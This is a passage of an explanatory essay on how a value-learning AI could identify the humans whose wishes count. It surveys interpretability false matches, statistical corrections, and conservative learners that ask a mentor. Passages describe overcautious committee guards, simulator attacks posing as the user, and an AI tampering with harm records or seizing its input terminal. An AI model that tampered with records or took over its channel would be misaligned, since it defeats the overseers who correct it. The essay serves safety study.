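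Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation with only a rough model of the user. That model might produce the right words without being detailed enough to count as an agent, and then the simulator could be the only user the AI found. Kosoy suggested counting rough models of agents as possible users too, or perhaps proving that any adequate rough model is itself an agent with similar goals. Neither idea was worked out in the exchange.

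More evidence could help rule out a rough model, because a long and varied conversation is harder for it to reproduce. But language models already imitate human conversation well without simulating a human brain, so a rough model might continue to match the evidence for a long time.

The critic also doubted that any procedure designed by humans could exclude every attack, because there might be so many. Kosoy replied that cryptographers also face a vast number of possible attacks, yet have protocols that withstand all of them if the model's assumptions hold and certain widely believed conjectures about computation are true. Kosoy hopes to turn the informal arguments about simulators into a theorem of the same kind.

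The comparison with cryptography shows that a large number of attacks doesn't make defence impossible. But many cryptographic protocols work because the defender has a secret key, and in Kosoy's argument the AI has no such secret. A simulator may know the AI's entire program, including the threshold. The defence depends on showing that nobody can reproduce the user's side of the conversation without also creating something that the AI would recognise as a user.

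## Do searches for concepts inside trained networks produce false matches?

Researchers who search a trained network's internal states for a given concept do find false matches. Their searches resemble, on a smaller scale, a value learner's search for the humans, which nobody can test yet. Some false matches are coincidences, which the usual statistical corrections remove. Others persist however much similar data is added, because the concept is easy to decode from the input or because the decoding rule is flexible enough to produce the match by itself.

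*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of spots tested. The paper argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, and that correcting for multiple comparisons solves only the easiest of them.

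### How researchers look for a concept

Each layer of a neural network computes a set of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from these numbers. To look for sentiment, a researcher might run a language model on film reviews labelled positive or negative, then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label. The weights define a direction in the space of activations.

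A sparse autoencoder finds many possible concepts at once, without labels. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers can then search the dictionary for a feature that is active when a given concept is present. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on single layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

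A causal-abstraction test starts from a guess about the algorithm that the network runs. The researcher maps each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, copies the values of that part from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Early versions tried one mapping after another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that instead gradually adjusts a mapping until it fits. This method finds matches that the old one missed, but it also makes it hard to tell how many alternatives were tried, as flexible models do in physics.

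### What an untrained network can match

To judge a match, researchers need a null distribution, the range of scores that the search produces when there is nothing to find. They can get one by shuffling the labels, or by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, and then repeating the whole search. After B repetitions,

p-value = (1 + number of repetitions that score at least as well as the real search) / (B + 1)

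With 100 repetitions the p-value can't go below about 1%.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies the method to the best match in a whole dictionary. The researchers compared each feature's average activation on two groups of inputs and found a largest difference of 31.55. They then shuffled the group labels 200 times. The largest difference averaged 1.43 across the shuffles and never reached 31.55, so the p-value is about 0.5%. As in the Tevatron search, this p-value already accounts for the whole search. The result shows that at least one feature distinguishes the two groups, but not what that feature represents.

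Random weights are often a harder test than shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports results for probes on BERT, an early language model, and on 100 copies with random weights. Sentiment probes did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained network, but their results on each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

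Another test used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some knowledge of geography.

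These results make sense because random layers scramble their input but keep much of the information in it. A probe can still detect that a review contains the word "terrible". This kind of match comes from real information in the input rather than chance, so a Bonferroni correction wouldn't remove it. A comparison with untrained networks shows how much of the match was already available from the input.

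Researchers have known about a related problem since at least 2019, when Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes. In a control task, the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and tests how well a probe can learn them. A probe that learns them easily can memorise, so its success with real labels is weaker evidence about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

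Removing the labels creates a different problem. In 2023 Burns and colleagues searched for a model's knowledge by looking for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Later that year, Farquhar and colleagues replied that many other features also meet this condition. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each text, the search could detect which word was added instead of whether the statement was true.

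### Features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The trained and random versions of the largest model scored about the same, but the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained version.

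The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced every word with fresh random noise. The random networks' features therefore matched something real, but mostly individual words. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, a sign that they were more abstract.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and fixed part of the autoencoder at or near random values. The partly random autoencoders did almost as well as the fully trained ones on standard tests:

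| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Describing features in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing what the model outputs | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The rest of each autoencoder still learned from real activations, so its features could respond to real concepts. The comparison shows that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

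In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best design recovered 43%. The autoencoders nonetheless accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. A randomly chosen true feature would have at least a 91% chance of being missing from any one of the three weaker dictionaries. "Human" is presumably a common concept, so it would be more likely to be included.

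### Selecting features by the hundred

Chance matches are easy to remove from a search of this size. Choosing one of 73,728 features takes 16.2 bits, and reaching 99% confidence takes another 6.6. If the right feature matched every label and each wrong one had a 50% chance of matching any given label, 23 labelled texts would be enough.

A real feature can be weakly associated with the labels without representing the concept, and a large sample can make that association highly significant. For example, a feature that only detects the word "excellent" might agree with the labels on 55% of 4,096 reviews. That is 6.4σ above chance, which is easily significant even after a Bonferroni correction across the dictionary.

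Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, searched for features related to sentiment in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. With 32,000 features, a test at the 5% level would select about 1,600 even if none were related to sentiment. Enkhbayar controlled the false discovery rate, the average share of false matches among the features a search selects.

The method gives every real feature a fake rival, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real features, but the researcher generates them without looking at the sentiment labels. A classifier then uses both sets to predict sentiment. The score for each feature is

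W = size of the real feature's weight − size of the knockoff's weight

For a useless feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W above t. The procedure picks the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 10%

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features on 4,096 film reviews and selected 129. At most 11 knockoffs could have outscored their real features by the same margin, because 12 would have pushed the ratio above 10%.

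Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and the rest do not, but some of the rest could have a real association too weak to reach the threshold. The 10% is an average over repeated searches, so false matches could make up more than 10% of this particular list. The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to imitate the real features well. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, whereas real features' activations are never negative and often exactly zero.

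A more common way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from m tests in increasing order and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most

k × q / m

where q is the target rate. It then selects the first k results. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies this to 18 tests of whether interfering with parts of six language models changes their behaviour, and 14 remain significant. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for single neurons that match single concepts, uses the stricter Bonferroni correction.

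Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient than Bonferroni only when many results pass. When k is one, the cut-off is q/m, the same as Bonferroni's. In the running example, about 1,001 candidates match with a p-value of one in a million. With a q of 10%, the cut-off for 1,001 results is one in 10 million, so the procedure selects none of them. A list of features for further study can include some mistakes, but a value learner needs one referent, so it gains little from the leniency.

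Even a correctly selected feature may have little influence on what the network does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used Benjamini–Hochberg to select 39 features in a language model completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

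The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, but the pattern held generally. Predictions based on the network's sensitivity to small changes gave the right direction for 91–97% of the features that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on correlations.

### When the decoding rule does the work

Causal-abstraction tests check what happens when researchers change the activations, so they avoid some of the problems with correlations. Sutter and colleagues showed that these tests can still match an algorithm to an untrained network. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records which person is the giver.

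Researchers usually require the mapping between the network and the algorithm to be linear. Sutter and colleagues also tried nonlinear mappings, which were small neural networks. With an eight-layer mapping, a Pythia model of 410 million parameters matched the algorithm almost perfectly before training and at every stage of it, even though the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. On a simpler task, nonlinear mappings reached over 80% accuracy with tiny, untrained networks.

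The theorem by Sutter and colleagues doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can already do the task. Even the nonlinear mappings sometimes failed. Their accuracy stayed near 50% for one algorithm that copies its first input and does the rest in a single step.

An untrained network keeps enough information about the sentence that a flexible mapping can do much of the computation itself. The mapping is then like a rule for decoding a simulation of the person from a dust grain. Replacing the trained network with a random one shows how much the mapping computes on its own, just as removing the grain would for the decoding rule.

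Testing on new data exposes a false match only if the new data differ from the training data in the right way. The mappings worked on sentences that Sutter and colleagues had kept out of training, so a learner that searched with half of its evidence and tested with the other half could still have accepted them. The mappings failed when the test sentences used names that had never appeared in training.

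Linear mappings were better evidence about the network, because their accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adds that, as of 2025, nobody knew of a variable that a pretrained large language model represented nonlinearly, although some small networks have nonlinear representations. This is a reason to try linear mappings first, but Sutter and colleagues could not find a principled reason to rule out nonlinear ones.

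### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Many explanations of the same trained network can also pass a strict test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that might compute XOR on its own.

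The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two possible algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like them. This search found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

XOR has only four input combinations, so its outputs provide at most four bits of evidence. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though using more than four gates brought no clear further improvement. These are toy networks, and nobody can check every circuit in a large language model.

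*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does the circuit containing only B. The two circuits are equally simple, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't help to choose between them. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only B fails to predict. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the circuit with both neurons passes every test.

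Language models contain similar redundancy. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study that found more than 800 directions in one model's activations, all at right angles to one another, that each made the model write code. They may all be correct answers to the question of what makes the model write code, but that behaviour alone doesn't show which of them, if any, corresponds to the concept a person has in mind.

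### Evidence that some matches are real

Some concepts appear in the expected form in different networks. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models from different families. They used neutral text to build a linear map between two models' activations, then transferred a probe from one model to the other. The transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance possible for a probe in the second model.

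Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers didn't search the second model for the concept. The translation fixed the probe's direction in advance. It is harder to rule out that the probe detects something that merely correlates with truth. If true statements tend to have a certain style, both models may have learned to detect that style, and a probe for it would transfer just as well.

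Steering is another check, in which a researcher adds a probe's direction to the activations and sees whether the model's output changes accordingly. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for a language model's internal states this way, using a second language model to judge the answers, and found that steering along each probe's direction moved the answers towards the intended state. Such a result is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker found that the two directions differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept that they tried.

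Claims that networks converge on similar concepts need a null distribution too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concerns the idea that different networks come to represent the world in the same way. It measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs, then measures again after shuffling the inputs so they no longer correspond. Because it compares many pairs of networks, it also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

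Shared concepts would shorten a value learner's search for "the humans", but Sadeghi and Becker's evidence covers only two concepts in three models, all trained on human language. A learner that built its world model mainly from physical measurements might have less in common with those models.

### The researcher's search and the AI's own

A false match in one of these experiments is a failure of the researcher's method and doesn't mean the network has confused two things. Probes can miss concepts that a network has and detect things it never uses.

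The experiments also look for concepts, while a value learner needs to find the particular entities a concept refers to. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions a human could help the learner recognise descriptions of people, but it wouldn't settle which entities in the world model are the people whose wishes count, or whether a simulated person is one of them. Most of these experiments looked for simpler things than "human" or "user", such as sentiment, parts of speech and logic gates.

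The results apply more directly if the designers do the searching. They might search a trained world model for a feature that represents people and define the AI's goal in terms of it, much as the programmers of Soares's diamond machine wrote a tool to find atoms. The designers could then repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model. If they found an equally good match there, the feature might only be detecting words such as "person", and an AI with that goal could succeed by producing text about people.

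## What should the learner do when several candidates survive?

After twenty choices, the learner in the running example has about 1,001 matching candidates. It can keep every candidate that the evidence has not ruled out and look for actions that are acceptable whichever one is right. If it instead picked one at random and called it the humans, it would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Keeping them all is less strict than the rule in Kosoy's PreDCA, which discards any hypothesis containing more than one user.

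### Ruling candidates out

Physicists who don't find a particle report the masses they have excluded. They test one mass at a time and exclude it if a particle of that mass would almost certainly have left a stronger signal than the one they saw. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of excluding the true mass. They apply no trial factor, however many masses they test, because a particle has only one mass and only the test of that mass can wrongly exclude it. More generally, if at most k of the tested hypotheses can be true at once, the trial factor is at most k. Grosso and colleagues trace this rule to Lockhart's *Note on Look Elsewhere Effect in Exclusion Testing* (2010).

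A value learner can test each candidate by supposing that it is the referent, and rejecting it if results at least as bad as the observed ones would then have a probability below α. The real humans are tested only once, so they survive with a probability of at least 1 − α, whether the list has a thousand candidates or 10^100. Statisticians call the survivors a confidence set.

The drawback is that the set can be enormous. Suppose the correct decoding rule gets each choice right 95% of the time, independently, and wrong candidates guess at random. The learner then has to tolerate some misses:

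| Choices | Misses allowed | Chance of rejecting the humans | Wrong survivors out of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1.6% | 1.3 million |
| 40 | 4 | 4.8% | 93 |
| 60 | 6 | 3.0% | 0.05 |
| 60 | 14 | 0.2 in a million | 21,000 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.5 in a million | 0.03 |

A list ten times as long would leave ten times as many wrong survivors, but the humans' chance of rejection would stay the same.

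Physicists can accept a 5% risk of wrongly excluding a particle because another experiment, or the same one with more data, will find it later. A learner that wrongly rules out the humans may never be able to correct the mistake, so it needs a much smaller α. The last two rows of the table suggest that this is practical, since reducing the risk from 3% to less than one in a million takes only about 40 more choices.

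No trial factor applies here because "the humans" is a single referent. If the learner tested people one by one, about eight billion of its hypotheses would be true, and with an α of 5% it could wrongly exclude 400 million people. To have a 95% chance of excluding nobody, it would need an α of about 6 × 10^-12 for each person.

### Acting only when the survivors agree

The learner can act when all the surviving candidates would choose the same action, and otherwise ask a person. Kosoy has proposed a rule of this kind for AIs that only make predictions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) works out the mathematics for a learner that imitates a person, called the demonstrator.

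The learner ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior probability. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to the demonstrator taking it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model assigns a 70% probability to the demonstrator answering "yes" and another assigns 40%, the learner answers "yes" 40% of the time, answers "no" 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 30% of the time.

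This lets any model in the set stop the learner from taking an action on its own. As long as the correct model is in the set, the learner never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. False models can still make it ask unnecessary questions.

Everything depends on the correct model staying in the set. If w is its prior probability, then

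probability that the correct model ever drops out ≤ α / w

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the reason by comparing the inverse of the correct model's probability to a share price. This price never rises on average, so nobody can expect to profit from holding the share. If it had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, investors could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting for that rise. The correct model's probability therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value, no matter how often the learner checks.

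In the running example, w is about 10^-9. To keep the risk below 1%, α must be below 10^-11, so the learner has to take seriously even candidates that seem extremely unlikely.

### How many questions?

A smaller α also means more questions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where the sum runs over all time and A is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, the learner must ask less and less often. But α has to be smaller than w, so the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If the correct model starts out ten times less probable, the limit rises 10,000-fold. In the running example, with two possible actions, it is about 5 × 10^43.

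In practice the learner may ask far fewer questions than the theorem's limit. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the learner had 531,441 models of how the agent chooses recommendations. With an α of 10^-14, it asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 time steps. About 12,000 of those steps called for a recommendation, and it asked at about 4% of them. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. If all the models start out equally likely, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50 questions.

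The number of questions depends on how the survivors disagree. If each question splits them evenly, 17 questions reduce 1,000 wrong candidates to an expected 0.008. But if each wrong candidate disagrees with the others about only one situation, a different one for each candidate, a learner that asks whenever any candidates disagree may have to ask 1,000 questions. So the number can grow as slowly as the logarithm of 1/w or as fast as 1/w. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether their fourth-power limit can be improved.

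They suggest letting the demonstrator make all the decisions at first, then treating the resulting probabilities as the new prior. In the running example, twenty choices would raise w from 10^-9 to about 10^-3, and the limit would fall to about 5 × 10^19. That limit is still too large to be useful, but the same choices also remove most of the candidates that could cause a disagreement.

Asking more questions doesn't help when the surviving candidates predict the same answers but disagree about what to do. One example is Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image of a person, which has the opposite wishes and acts against them. It predicts every answer correctly, so it stays in the set, but it objects to everything the person wants. A learner that gave it a veto would never act. The designers would have to exclude it by assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue for other reasons.

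### Preparing for the worst survivor

A learner can judge an action by how badly it might turn out, instead of asking what a person would do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reward-seeking agent that does this. The agent considers its world models from most to least probable, stopping when their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. For each plan, it finds the model in which the plan does worst, then chooses the plan with the best worst case. It lets a trusted person, the mentor, decide if the mentor seems likely to do much better or if every plan's worst case is zero reward.

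Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause anything unprecedented, even if the designers never described the event they fear. For any event that has not yet happened, the agent's list contains a copy of the true model with one change, that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. The copy predicts everything correctly until then, so no evidence can remove it. As long as it is among the models the agent considers, it vetoes every plan that would cause the event. The guarantee is

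probability that the agent is the first to cause the event ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the weight of the copy relative to the true model. Suppose that w is 10^-9, as in the running example, and that describing the event takes ten bits, which makes c about 1/1,000. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent would have to consider models covering all but 10^-14 of its belief.

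The probability of asking the mentor eventually falls to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how many questions the agent asks before that. They cite a 2019 result by Kosoy that limits an agent's total losses if the agent has an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the true one.

Bengio and colleagues use the worst case to block individual actions. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, but only one theory is correct and nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. But if the committee rejects any action that even one member considers too dangerous, it allows only actions that are safe enough under the correct theory. When the theories don't fit equally well, the committee consists of those that pass the same α test as Cohen and colleagues' models. If α is less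 than δ × w, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate on the committee. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a safer kind of system called Scientist AI, cites this result.

A large committee would block almost everything. If each of the 1,000 wrong candidates in the running example has an independent 1% chance of objecting to a harmless action, the action has a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting past all of them. With only ten wrong candidates left, the chance would be 90%.

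Bengio and colleagues saw this kind of overcaution in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten levers with unknown average payouts, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. With α close to zero, the committee rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to one, it allowed nearly every lever and explosions were common. At intermediate values, the committee did about as well as a simpler rule that averaged the estimates of all the theories. Since the correct theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,024, a 95% guarantee would have required an α below 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data the learner has.

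Caution is more useful against look-alikes, which more evidence may never remove. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories, one about whether harm has occurred and the other about whether the system has recorded it. The two make the same predictions while the recording works, and if it ever fails, the data will favour the second. A learner that had to pick one might pick wrongly, but a committee with a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the committee will reject the first attempt to tamper. Similarly, a value learner that can't tell the person at the keyboard from the keyboard itself could avoid anything that would be bad under either interpretation, including taking over the keyboard.

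### Whom does the learner ask?

Asking a person seems circular when the learner doesn't know which things are people. Cohen and Hutter's agents avoid this because their designers give them a mentor in advance. The agent has a channel for requests, and whatever comes back through it counts as the mentor's choice. Bengio and colleagues likewise assume a source of data about harm and leave building it to future work.

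A value learner's designers could also give it a fixed channel, such as a terminal in a locked room. The learner could then ask questions without knowing what people are made of, which would remove part of the search. But the guarantees would apply to whoever or whatever answers. If an intruder sits down at the terminal, the learner will imitate the intruder, so the designers would have to keep the terminal physically secure.

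The person at the terminal is also only one human. The learner could ask that person to identify others, for example by showing descriptions of several candidates and asking which are human. The answers would rule out many dust grains, but the candidate "whatever the terminal approves of" would fit every answer, just as "whatever gets the button pressed" fits every label in the strawberry example.

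It may be safer for the learner to ask a mentor "What would you do?" than "May I do this?" Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out.

### Screening and confirmation

A list of 1,000 candidates is a reasonable result if the learner treats it only as a shortlist. Grosso and colleagues recommend this approach for physics searches that use machine learning to look for anything unusual. The first stage flags anomalies that reach 3σ after correction for the search. Physicists then choose a specific explanation for each anomaly and test it on new data, where it has to reach 5σ. The first threshold mainly determines the amount of follow-up work and how likely the search is to miss a real signal.

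In one simulation, ten of 50 groups of collisions contained a signal. The Bonferroni correction found an average of 3.4 of the ten and produced at least one false lead in 4% of searches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found an average of 4.9 but produced false leads in 22% of searches, which is acceptable for a shortlist.

For a value learner, the new data could be choices a person makes after the learner has fixed its shortlist and each candidate's decoding rule. Choices the learner influenced while acting on its leading candidate would not count, because it might have steered the person towards what that candidate predicts.

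New questions can be much more informative than new observations. If ordinary choices each provide 0.1 bits of evidence, the learner needs about 166 of them to narrow its list of 1,001 candidates to one with 99% confidence. If it can find questions that split the surviving candidates evenly, it needs only 17 questions.

Screening doesn't reduce the total evidence required. The first 20 bits and the remaining 16.6 add up to the same 36.5 as before, allowing for rounding.

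Grosso and colleagues add that a screening method should show why it flagged an anomaly, so that physicists can discard those caused by errors in their model of the background. A learner's designers could similarly discard any decoding rule that works equally well without the dust grain it supposedly decodes.

### How sure is sure enough?

The 99% confidence used so far is arbitrary. How sure a learner should be depends on what it is about to do. Suppose that asking a person costs c and always leads to the right action, while acting on the wrong candidate costs L. If the learner's leading candidate has a probability P of being right, acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − P) × L. The learner should act only if

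(1 − P) × L < c

For a billion wrong candidates, and with the cost of a question as the unit, this gives:

| Cost of a wrong identification (L) | Required probability (P) | Bits of evidence | Choices at 0.1 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 33.1 | 331 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 43.2 | 432 |
| 1 billion | 99.9999999% | 59.8 | 598 |

The first row might represent ordering the wrong lunch, and the last an irreversible change to how a country is governed, yet the two rows differ by only 267 choices. The same learner could therefore order lunch on its own and still ask about politics. If all the surviving candidates want the same thing, identifying the wrong one does no harm for that decision, and the learner can act with much less evidence.

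Being able to reverse a mistake lowers L, but only if someone notices the mistake in time:

L = (chance of noticing × cost of repair) + (chance of not noticing × permanent damage)

Suppose a mistake does a billion units of harm if it becomes permanent and ten if people repair it in time. If people notice 99% of mistakes in time, L is still about 10 million, almost all of it from the other 1%. The learner then needs only 6.6 fewer bits than if nobody ever noticed. To bring L down to about 10,000, people could miss at most one mistake in 100,000. They can't rely on the learner to notice its own mistakes, because if it has taken a company for the humans, it may treat a person's complaints as irrelevant.

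For the most serious decisions, the learner may be unable to reach the required probability. If it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to the humans being missing from its list, and has no way to reduce that chance, it can never be 99.9999999% sure of any candidate. It should not make such decisions alone, however many choices it has recorded.

Asking helps only if the right person answers. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the answer comes from the wrong source and leads to the same billion-unit mistake, each question has an expected loss of about a million units. If leaving things as they are loses only 1,000 units, the learner should do nothing.
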